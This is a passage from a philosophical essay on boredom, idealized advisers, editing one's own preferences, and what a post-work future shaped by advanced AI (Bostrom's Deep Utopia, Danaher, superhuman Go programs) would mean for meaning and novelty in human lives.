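3. She forgets each life before she begins the next. Her judgements in different lives may then conflict, and she needs some way to combine them.

Boredom makes the second option especially difficult. An eighteen-year-old girl from an inland village may be overwhelmed when she first sees the sea. An adviser who remembers ten thousand lives has seen the sea for the first time in most of them and finds it stale. She may find any human life monotonous, including the most varied one available to the girl. Sobel even suggests that a fully informed self might despise the actual person's life and wish her dead.

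Gwern dismisses this suggestion as anthropomorphism, since a sufficiently powerful adviser need not have human weaknesses. That is a fair reply to the worry about going mad from too much information, but not to the one about boredom. If the adviser can be bored, ten thousand lives will probably have biased her against ordinary ones. If her designer has removed her boredom so that she can judge fairly, she lacks the trait whose value she is supposed to assess. Getting tired of things is one of the limitations these theories remove, and Sobel writes, in a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

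Railton's version avoids part of the problem, because his adviser only has to say what the girl should want. The adviser can know that the sea is new to the girl, though not to herself. But she still has to decide how much that newness is worth compared with, say, a safer life at home, and she may have lost her own sense of newness long ago.

Other replies accept an imperfect adviser. Gwern points out that Sobel's argument requires the adviser never to make a mistake, which no moral theory can guarantee. Gwern also describes two theses from 2006. In one, Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and using points to settle ties. He thinks a roughly accurate ranking is good enough, as it is for flavours of ice cream. In the other, Anton Tupa argues that the adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without taking the point of view of the person living it.

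An imperfect adviser can settle easy cases. A reader of Gwern's summary compared a person who spends the day with a good book to one who spends it being attacked by angry baboons, and said he could easily judge those lives. Gwern answered that solving one easy case doesn't show that every case has a solution. Whether a contented carver lives better than a restless inventor is a hard case, and small differences in how the adviser feels about repetition could change her answer.

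Even a reliable adviser might lack authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, says Rosati also thinks full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although people may have ideals that conflict with those motives. Suppose a man drops every hobby within a week but admires people who stick with things. An adviser who shared only his restlessness would recommend more hobbies. Beaulieu replies that the man's ideals are among his motives, so the adviser would share those too. The adviser would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

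### Choosing how to reflect

Carlsmith thinks this last difficulty is the main one (*On the limits of idealized values*, 2021). Information can stop someone from drinking petrol he has mistaken for gin, but it can't settle which to give up when a person wants both adventure and peace.

He also asks which experiences reflection should include. Suppose a machine produces bliss, and people who spend time in it usually come to think that bliss is the highest good. People who try the machine as part of their reflection will probably favour bliss, but those who don't may be missing something important. The same problem arises with boredom, since almost anyone who spent a year as Peer might come to think that table legs are wonderful.

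A person could choose whichever way of reflecting she now thinks is best, but she might be wrong about that. Choosing the one her ideal self would approve of is circular, because she needs a way of reflecting to find out who her ideal self is. Carlsmith adds that someone who could brainwash her into caring only about paperclips could probably also make her grateful for it. So if she praises an edit after undergoing it, that is weak evidence that the edit was good for her.

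A reader commenting on Gwern's summary quotes a related objection from the philosopher David Enoch. People keep a watch's battery charged because they want the watch to match the real time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, they wouldn't have this reason to charge it. Similarly, if a person's preferences make things good for her, it is unclear why she should improve them before acting on them. She could answer that she wants to act on better-informed preferences, which is a good enough reason for her but not for someone who doesn't want that.

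Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their imagined better selves as advisers and then decide for themselves. He allows that many ways of reflecting might still lead to many of the same conclusions. For example, none of his remotely plausible ideal selves wants to spend its life eating as many bricks as possible. But there is less reason to expect agreement about boredom. In a later essay, Carlsmith reports that some of his friends endorse a future that repeats the best experience for ever. He calls the idea that people's values would converge if they reflected a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

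How much someone should defer to an idealized self may depend on how settled her values are. A reader of Carlsmith's 2021 essay argued that people who are unsure what they want have the most to gain from open-ended reflection, while people with firm convictions could lose something they care about. A woman who is sure she wants a varied life could use reflection to work out the details and still refuse any process that might make her content with life in one room.

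### Two judges of one life

Suppose a woman is considering an edit that would make her love repetition. Before the edit, she rates a varied life 100 and a repetitive one 10. After it, she would rate the varied life 80 and the repetitive one 100. She will lead the varied life if she refuses the edit and the repetitive one if she accepts it. Each version of her endorses its own values. The table shows how the two lives score under five rules for choosing between them.

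| Rule | Varied life | Repetitive life |
|---|---|---|
| The unedited self decides | 100 | 10 |
| The edited self decides | 80 | 100 |
| The self who leads each life rates it | 100 | 100 |
| Both selves count equally | 90 | 55 |
| The less satisfied self decides | 80 | 10 |

Letting the unedited self decide would be a bad rule for children, though it seems natural here because she is the one making the choice. A boy of eight might rate a life of playing tag at 100 and a life of adult work and conversation at 10. Yet nobody thinks it is bad for children to grow up, as Bostrom and Ord (2006) observe in *The Reversal Test*, although it changes them profoundly. The woman could reply that growing up involves learning, whereas the edit would teach her nothing. That is a good reason to trust the adult over the boy, but it doesn't explain why only the unedited woman's judgment should count.

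Letting the edited self decide is worse, because almost any edit could produce a self who approves of it. If an edit made the woman love counting tiles, she would approve of it as readily as one that made her love music.

The philosopher Krister Bykvist defends the third rule in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. He argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led has no bearing on how good that life is for her. By this rule, the woman's two options are equally good, and if the edit could raise the repetitive life to 101, she should accept it, even though she now rates that life 10. The rule will probably appeal to people who think the contented Sisyphus has a good life, but not to those who pity him.

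If both selves count equally, the varied life is better, because the edited self doesn't mind it much. It is still better as long as the unedited self gets more than about 18% of the total weight. But if each self's opinion counts in proportion to how long she lives, a woman who has the edit at 40 should prefer the repetitive life when her edited self will live for more than 180 years.

Any rule that adds the scores also assumes that 100 means the same thing before and after the edit. Suppose the edit made her feel everything ten times as strongly, so that she rated the two lives 800 and 1,000. The repetitive life would then have the higher average, 505 against 450, because the edited self's scores were larger. Engineers could decide any such comparison by making the edited self feel things more strongly.

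The last rule is to choose the life that neither self would find terrible. It works well here because the edited self would still be fairly happy with variety. If she rated the varied life 10 instead of 80, the two selves' scores would mirror each other, and neither this rule nor a simple average would favor either life. We would then have to decide which self was the better judge, and that requires a view about whether variety is good.

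### Whether an evolved origin discredits boredom

A critic of boredom might try to disqualify the unedited judge by pointing out where her preference came from.

1. People tire of repetition because this helped their ancestors leave descendants.
2. It would have helped them whether or not repetition makes a life worse.
3. So the fact that people tire of repetition is no evidence that it makes a life worse.
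4. So people should drop the preference on reflection.

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth doesn't follow. If a broken thermometer reads 20 degrees, the reading is no evidence about the temperature, which may still be 20 degrees. The argument removes one reason for thinking that repetition is bad, and leaves people where they would be with no evidence either way.

Dismissing the love of novelty because it evolved would also discredit far too much, since kindness and the dislike of pain evolved as well. A hedonist who uses this argument therefore risks undermining his own view. He could reply that people can tell pain is bad when they feel it, without having to infer this from the fact that they avoid it. But someone who loves discovery may claim to recognise its value just as directly. The hedonist will say she has only noticed that discovery feels good. Their disagreement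 can't be settled by pointing to evolution, because both reactions evolved.

Whether the origin of a preference matters depends on what makes a life good. If some lives are better than others whatever anyone thinks, a preference is like Enoch's watch, and its owner should worry if nothing ever set it to the right time. If a person's own considered preferences determine what is good for her, they have no independent standard to match, so their origin matters only if learning about it would change her mind.

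Learning where a desire came from can lead someone to reject it. In Carlsmith's example, Betty feels passionate about a cause, but she would reject the feeling if she learned that it came from wanting to impress a friend. Similarly, a man might stop wanting a new phone every year once he saw how much of the desire came from advertising. Few people react this way to learning that a desire evolved. Parents who find out why evolution made them love their children don't usually love them less.

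Evolution need not have set people's boredom at the right level. Bostrom and Ord, writing mainly about intelligence, explain why evolved traits are often not the best ones for people now. Circumstances have changed since the traits evolved. The human sweet tooth, for example, was useful when sugar was scarce. Drawbacks that once limited a trait may have disappeared, and evolution may never have produced a better version. Selection also favours traits that help people leave descendants, whether or not those traits help them live well.

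These reasons could favor making people either less prone to boredom or more so. People with phones can replace anything dull within seconds, so a tendency to get bored that suited their ancestors may now stop them from finishing a book. But exploring used to involve a serious risk of starving or being eaten. Now that it is mostly safe, people might do better if they were more restless.

### If less boredom would be worse, would more be better?

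Bostrom and Ord propose a test for whether people defend the present level of a trait only because it is the present level. Someone who thinks that changing the trait in one direction would be bad is asked about a small change in the other direction. If they think that would be bad too, they have to explain why people are already at the best level. Most possible levels are not the best one, so without an explanation, their view probably comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for how things are.

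There is substantial evidence for this bias. In one study that Bostrom and Ord describe, California electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it, and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

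If someone objects to making people slower to tire of things, the test is to ask whether people should become quicker to tire. Hardly anyone would want that, and Bostrom and Ord list faster boredom among the harms that critics expect from greater intelligence. Anyone who rejects both changes therefore needs to explain why people should keep tiring of things at the rate they do now.

Yudkowsky's two extreme cases, the mind that replays one experience and the aliens who tire of games too fast to get good at them, suggest that the best level of boredom is somewhere in between. But they don't show whether that is our current level, or a higher or lower one.

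A better defence of the current level is that changing it would be disruptive and risky. Bostrom and Ord accept that such drawbacks can be decisive for some traits. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would have no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes and doorways. Changing how quickly people tire of things could disrupt marriages and careers as well as games, and nobody knows by how much.

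To account for costs like these, Bostrom and Ord add a second test, which they illustrate with a poison that lowers everyone's intelligence. In a version about boredom, a gas makes everyone tire of things a little faster, and doctors offset it with a permanent treatment. When the gas disappears years later, the treatment still works, so people will tire of things a little more slowly than they did before the gas arrived. If nobody would want to release more gas to prevent this, there is a strong case that the treatment would have been good even if the gas had never existed.

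But this test can also be run in reverse. In the reversed version, the gas makes everyone tire of things more slowly, and doctors offset it with a treatment that makes them tire faster. When the gas disappears, people are a little more restless than they were before the gas. Someone who says to leave things alone in both versions implies that either less or more boredom would be an improvement. This is less likely with intelligence, because few people would want to offset an unexpected gain in it. With boredom, the test may show that a person dislikes interfering without showing which change would be better.

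The first test is also weaker for large changes. Bostrom and Ord note that the wider a range is, the less surprising it is that the best level lies somewhere within it. Their test is therefore a much stronger challenge to someone who objects to reducing boredom slightly than to someone who objects to abolishing it. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that people can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlook, and that it is useful in fewer circumstances than they think.

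### What people say they would change

Surveys about Nozick's experience machine show how much the status quo can affect judgements about a whole life. Philosophers have often assumed that people refuse to enter the machine because they want more than pleasant experiences. Felipe De Brigard tested this in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010) by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could choose to leave. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay. Those told that they were really rich artists living in Monaco divided evenly.

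If people simply preferred reality, far more than half of them should have left for Monaco. But the prison result is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone can value reality a great deal and still not want to live in it as a prisoner. People who cared only about pleasant experience would have had no obvious reason to give up a life they knew for one that might feel no better. The even split could reflect attachment to familiar friends and places as well as indifference to whether they were real.

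Dan Weijers tried to reduce this attachment in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014). About 84% of people refused the machine when he gave them a version of Nozick's original question. When he asked them to choose for a stranger who had already spent about half his time in one, slightly more than half chose the machine. People may feel freer to ignore reality when choosing for someone else, but the size of the change suggests that the usual refusal is partly a preference for keeping the life one already has.

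The machine is an imperfect guide to boredom, because a person without boredom would still live in the real world. It is most relevant to people who want the thrill of learning. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Scope Insensitivity*, a LessWrong discussion, is keen to understand how the universe works but wonders whether it would be safer to get the same feelings from a virtual reality.

Researchers could adapt De Brigard's question to boredom. They could ask people whether they would give up their boredom, and also ask them to imagine that doctors had suppressed it since birth, that they had happily done the same few things all their lives, and that they could now stop the treatment. If people chose to keep boredom in the first case and to stay without it in the second, their answers would mostly reflect a preference for the status quo. If they chose boredom both times, they would seem to want it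 for some other reason.

In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (2008), Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin studied a different reason for refusing edits. They asked young, healthy people which abilities they would be willing to improve with a drug. People were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as how comfortable they felt with others, than traits they considered less fundamental, such as memory. Whether they found an enhancement morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it themselves.

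However, the reluctance depended on how Riis and colleagues described the drug. When an advertisement said it enabled people to be who they really were, rather than more than that, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait, and their preference for changing less fundamental ones disappeared. A considered view about the self should not change so easily with the wording of an advertisement, though people may have been responding to a real difference between recovering something and replacing it. Wei Dai's music lover wants back a feeling he used to have, so he could see an edit as a recovery, whereas a man who had never cared about table legs would have nothing to recover.

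## What a future with advanced technology should hold

Wei Dai's music lover has to decide about one edit while the rest of life goes on as before. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* imagines people making such decisions after machines have taken over nearly everything they used to do. These people would have to choose how to spend their days and how to feel about them.

### When nobody needs the effort

Bostrom uses the term "shallow redundancy" for a future in which machines do almost every job better and more cheaply than people can. People might still want more than they have. In Clearer Thinking's interview *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. But people who wanted more money could not earn it by working, because no employer would have a reason to hire them. Hammerton explains that Bostrom considers shallow redundancy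 a relatively superficial problem, which a culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. Many children and retired people already live well without jobs.

Deep redundancy extends to what people do in their free time. Suppose a retired man goes to the gym to stay fit and studies Italian to talk to his neighbours. In Bostrom's imagined future, nanobots could condition his muscles while he slept, and a brain edit could teach him Italian overnight. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* reports Bostrom's finding that many activities people think they value for their own sake are partly means to something else. Even parents would have less reason to look after their child themselves if an AI nanny were better for the child.

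How much the man loses depends on why he does these things. If he likes the company at the gym enough to keep going once he can be fit without exercise, he can carry on. If he would stop, he has lost a reason to get up in the morning. Bostrom compares the need to do such things to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and asks whether people without that need would become "contented pleasure blobs".

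### Goals set up to be striven for

Bostrom's main replacement for these needs is artificial purpose. People in his utopia would adopt goals that they can achieve only by their own efforts, much as golfers and Suits's utopians do.

An artificial goal like this gives people something to do. It can demand skill and patience, and people can make real friends while pursuing it, but it doesn't give them much reason to persist. A golfer can drop the goal as soon as it becomes tiresome without leaving anyone worse off, whereas a mother fetching medicine for her son can't.

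Bostrom answers that other people can give us a reason to do things ourselves. If a woman wants her brother to be happy, and he wants her to do something herself, no machine can do it for her. Astral Codex Ten calls this "a little gimmicky" and gives the example of someone who pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The pledge is especially weak if preferences can be edited, because the friend could fairly reply that removing the sadness would be much easier than climbing the mountain.

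A girl who wants her father to read to her also gives him something that only he can do, but she didn't adopt the wish to keep him busy, and few people would suggest editing it away. Set-up goals seem to matter most when somebody has an independent reason to care about them. Bostrom's better examples are of this kind, such as a community that wants to continue a tradition and so can't send robots to perform the rituals. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, adds that a couple might be disappointed by a wedding speech written by an AI, even a good one.

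Bostrom calls reasons like these "quiet values". He thinks people hardly notice them now because urgent needs hide them, much as the sun hides the stars during the day. This is a hopeful guess, and some of these values may also depend on urgent needs, since a harvest feast means more to people who were once afraid of going hungry.

Games may also work less well in such a world. In a thought experiment on Astral Codex Ten, a computer can predict exactly how much anyone will be able to lift after a year's training. This would ruin weightlifting for spectators but matter less to someone who enjoys training. Yudkowsky describes a worse problem in *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a summary of his essays on what would make a future worth living in. He argues that an easy way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to people who refuse to take the easy way.

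Bostrom briefly suggests zones without helpful machines. Astral Codex Ten asks what should happen if a climber in such a zone falls into a crevasse and begs for rescue. Rescuing her would mean she was never in mortal danger, but refusing would mean letting someone die to keep a game exciting. However, mountaineers today accept rescue when they can get it, and few think this makes their climbs unreal. A zone could therefore exclude most help from machines and still rescue people whose lives are at risk.

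### How much pleasure would make up for lost meaning

Bostrom is optimistic partly because he thinks a utopian life could be rich enough in other ways to make up for having less meaning. Its pleasures would include contemplating beauty and understanding truths, and he says pleasure itself may turn out to be the most important thing. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against lost meaning, which we need to know before we can judge whether they make up for it.

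To see how much depends on this, suppose a good life today scores 40 for enjoyment and 40 for meaning, while a utopian life scores 100 for enjoyment and 10 for meaning.

| Way of combining the scores | Life today | Utopian life |
|---|---|---|
| Add them | 80 | 110 |
| Multiply them | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| Count only the lower one | 40 | 10 |

If we add the scores for enjoyment and meaning, utopia comes out well ahead. If we multiply them, utopia is better only if its enjoyment score exceeds 160. If we count only the lower of the two scores, no amount of enjoyment can make utopia better. A hedonist would leave out the meaning score.

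Bostrom could also argue that the score of 10 for meaning is too low. He discusses the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory that a meaningful life has to produce value in the world, which people could no longer do if all their effort were redundant. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating what is good isn't enough. If it is enough, and the utopian life scores 20 for meaning, that life also comes out ahead when the scores are multiplied, with 2,000. Hammerton accepts that Bostrom describes a plausible theory on which the utopian life is meaningful, but points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories.

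### A life of games

The legal scholar John Danaher makes a more enthusiastic case for games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that paid work is bad for most people and that society should hasten its end. But machines that free a clerk from data entry may also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, work that people find much more worthwhile. People could try to keep up by merging with machines, but Danaher prefers that they leave these tasks to the machines and spend their time on games, virtual worlds, friends and family.

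Danaher's chapter *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (2019) adds triviality as a condition to Suits's definition of a game. Winning may make the players happy or improve their characters, but it serves a higher purpose only by accident. This condition keeps the definition from covering everything. For example, a pointless office job isn't a game, because the person doing it needs the wages.

Danaher's main argument is that people flourish when they dedicate themselves to a craft, as a master furniture-maker does. The need to earn a living interferes with this, for example by forcing the furniture-maker to produce more tables of lower quality. In a world of games, the furniture-maker could take as long as he liked.

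That is a real advantage, but usefulness also helps to set the standards of a craft. A chair-maker can tell that a joint is bad because the chair breaks when somebody sits on it. If nobody needed her chairs, she would have to rely more on the opinion of other chair-makers. Chess players manage well with standards of this kind, but the desire for status could distort the craft as money did. Danaher admits that this could happen but replies that such a world would still be better than ours.

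Danaher also argues that people may have a duty to step aside. If self-driving cars are safer, someone who insists on driving puts others at risk for her own satisfaction. This argument is convincing for driving and surgery, but it doesn't apply to harmless activities, such as an amateur slowly proving a theorem. It also doesn't show that people who step aside will have equally good lives. Danaher says that there are many human goods and that it is hard to rank ways of life that combine them differently. But this makes it harder for him to maintain that life without work would be better.

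*Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* agrees with Danaher that automation would remove some sources of meaning, but argues that games could not adequately replace them. It suggests that social work and more passive relationships with meaningful things could make life meaningful enough.

### After the machines got better

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and chess programs have since become much stronger than any human. People still play chess, watch human tournaments, and treat help from a program as cheating. So a challenge can stay attractive even when machines are better at it. But chess players also have jobs, children and other things that depend on them, so their experience is weak evidence about whether games could fill a whole life.

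The South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol lost 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became the best player, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". Other professionals kept playing. A machine's superiority seems to harm people who want to be the best much more than people who want a good game.

Go also provides evidence about novelty. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better decisions and more often chose moves without precedent in the record, and the quality of these new moves also improved.

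Machines can therefore reveal possibilities that people had overlooked for generations. But a player who copies an unfamiliar move from a program has learned something without discovering it, and the record of moves doesn't show which were copied and which were invented. The data also stop five years after Lee's defeat, so they can't show whether players will still find new moves once they have absorbed what the programs can teach. Some chess players, tired of memorised openings, have regained novelty by playing a variant with an added rule that shuffles the back row into any of 960 starting positions.

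Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with more than 3,500 people, reported in *Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* in *Scientific Reports*. Some participants did an ordinary work task, such as writing or brainstorming, with a generative AI system and then did another task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task but not on the second. They were also less motivated and more bored during the second task than people who had worked alone throughout, although they felt more in control when they went back to working alone.

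This result matters for artificial purpose, in which people do without help they know they could have. If using a shortcut makes the unaided version of a task duller, people surrounded by shortcuts may find their games dull. But the participants spent only a short period on tasks that researchers had assigned. A cyclist who drives to the start of a race doesn't usually find cycling boring, because she has chosen to do it the hard way. A better test would follow people for years as they pursued a difficult hobby they had chosen, with and without access to a machine that could do it for them.

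Mathematicians were arguing about computer-assisted proofs long before AI systems began to write proofs. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy that followed reflected people's desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with whether the proof was correct.

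If Thurston was right, mathematicians would still have plenty to do after machines had proved everything, as long as the proofs were hard to follow. They would have less to do if the machines could also explain every proof perfectly. Those explanations would delight mathematicians who wanted to understand, but anyone who wanted to work things out for herself might have to avoid them. Yudkowsky takes her side in his laws, where he warns that telling people truths they haven't yet figured out doesn't always help them.

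### One surgeon in four worlds

Suppose a 45-year-old surgeon plays the cello in an amateur quartet, and machines now operate better than she does. She stops operating because her patients' lives matter more than her enjoyment of surgery. People who hold any of the main positions can agree that she should stop, but they disagree about what should come next.

Yudkowsky wrote his laws for authors and futurists who want to imagine a world where people might want to live. Under these laws, people should have a supply of new things that keeps up with how fast they learn, and high-quality challenges in place of drudgery. They should become more capable over time, but slowly enough to make sense of what they have learned. Their actions should have lasting consequences, so that their lives are more than a series of unconnected games. The surgeon might learn to build cellos with tools she understands,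 for a small community that plays them. Much more capable minds would stay out of her way, unless engineers changed her so that she didn't mind being unnecessary.

Pearce would redesign her motivation but could leave her activities unchanged. She could build the same cellos and attend the same rehearsals, but a bad rehearsal would still feel wonderful, though less so than a good one. In a world of games, she might operate on simulated patients under rules that allowed only the instruments she trained with, and her skill would be real even though nobody needed it.

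A world arranged for variety would change an amateur cellist's life least. On MacAskill's Saturation View, one more amateur cellist would add almost as much value as the first, unless enormous numbers of them already existed. The theory would matter more when a civilisation was deciding which trillion minds to create.

| World | Her week | If the quartet gets stale | What she might lack |
|---|---|---|---|
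| Yudkowsky's laws | Builds cellos and learns acoustics | She gets bored and finds something harder | Freedom from frustration |
| Pearce's motivation | Whatever she likes | Playing feels less wonderful, so she moves on | A reason to care about discovery, if only feelings count |
| Variety across lives | Whatever she likes | Nothing, unless too many lives are like hers | Variety in her own life |
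| Games | Surgery competitions and the quartet | She adds a rule or changes games | Anyone who needs her |

These worlds are easier to combine than they seem. She could build cellos with Pearce's motivation, enter a surgery competition on Saturdays, and live in a civilisation whose other members were nothing like her. The worlds conflict if she asks for an edit that would make her love playing the same quartet every day for a thousand years. Pearce has no obvious reason to refuse her, as long as she has met her duties to others. In his laws, Yudkowsky advises changing the environment before changing minds, and making small mental changes before large ones, so he would have her first try new music and new friends to play it with.

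### Letting people choose

One answer is to let each person decide. Nobody has settled which kind of life is best, and anyone who designs a utopia tends to design it for people like themselves. Hanson makes this complaint in his review, *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*. He thinks Bostrom is asking what academics in rich Western societies would want, and notes that Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants. Bayesian Investor adds that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which would make its loss less of a problem.

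Yudkowsky noticed the same tendency in himself. In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), he describes feeling revulsion at inventing a world that suited him but probably wouldn't suit others. He then tried to invent a better world that would shock him. In one version, people kept scientific knowledge secret so that everyone could have the pleasure of discovering it, and he began to wonder whether it might be good to get rid of textbooks. He warns that a proposal isn't right merely because it is shocking. But if his opinions could change that much during his own exercise, it would be risky to impose his first design on everyone forever.

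His laws show the same danger. One is that people should live by their own strength, making and doing things for themselves as hunter-gatherers did. In the discussion of *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) doesn't mind if others live that way but objects to enforcing it. She doesn't want to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while she works out how to fire pots for cooking. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, replies that nobody should program such laws into an AI, and that the AI should instead have a way to work out what the rules ought to be. This avoids making a crude list permanent, but people would still disagree about how the AI should work out the rules.

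A cautious policy would allow reversible edits first, though some of these would be permanent in practice. If an edit makes the surgeon love the quartet and lose all interest in anything else, she will never ask to have it undone. An edit that wore off after a year would be safer, because she would remember what contentment felt like and could decide whether to repeat it with her old interests restored. Her friends might still have drifted away while she was playing.

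### Why individual choice may not be enough

The best argument against leaving everything to individuals is that a very long life gives them too many chances to make a mistake. Yudkowsky calls dangerous temptations that are always on offer "devil's offers", because a person can never have a single moment of weakness. Suppose that in any year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone accepts a permanent edit she would normally refuse. The chance that she has accepted it after n years is

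1 − 0.999ⁿ

About 5% of people would have the edit after 50 years, about 63% after 1,000 years, and more than 99% after 5,000 years, even though nearly everyone without it would refuse it in a typical year. If the edit wore off after a year and nobody renewed it, only about 1 person in 1,000 would have it at any time. So a rule about how long edits last could matter more than how wisely people choose. Yudkowsky suggests that more dangerous options should have more difficult locks, which would lower the chance of someone choosing the edit in any given year.

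Individual choices also affect other people. If the cellist's husband edits himself to want nothing but table legs, she loses his company without having chosen anything. If her friends all come to prefer AI companions, they may no longer need her conversation. Parents would have to choose for their children, who can't consent to being born with or without the capacity for boredom. If everyone separately chose the happiest life available, they might all choose the same one. Nobody would be wrong about their own happiness, but anyone who values variety across lives would think the world had lost a great deal.

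These are good reasons for some common rules, but not for giving everyone the same life. Different communities could try different ways of living, as in the archipelago with various levels of utopia that Astral Codex Ten imagines. Suppose there are four plausible ways to live, only one is good, and nobody knows which. If a government picks one for everybody, there is a 75% chance that everybody lives badly. If a quarter of the population tries each, a quarter are certain to live well. If half of the others then notice which way is good and switch to it, the share living well rises to 62.5%.

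Spreading people across communities doesn't improve the average at first, because the average is 25% either way. It improves only when people notice that another community is better and are able to move there. A community that made its members perfectly content would keep them even if it had chosen badly, and so would one that raised children without the capacity for boredom. Communities could protect against this by allowing visitors, teaching children about other ways of life and letting strong edits lapse from time to time.

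Letting edits lapse would itself be a rule for everyone, and a contented table-leg carver like Peer might object to it. He would have to spend a few days every year as someone who might find his work dull. That is a real burden, particularly if he always chose to go back to carving. But if he didn't want to go back, he could find that out only during those few days.
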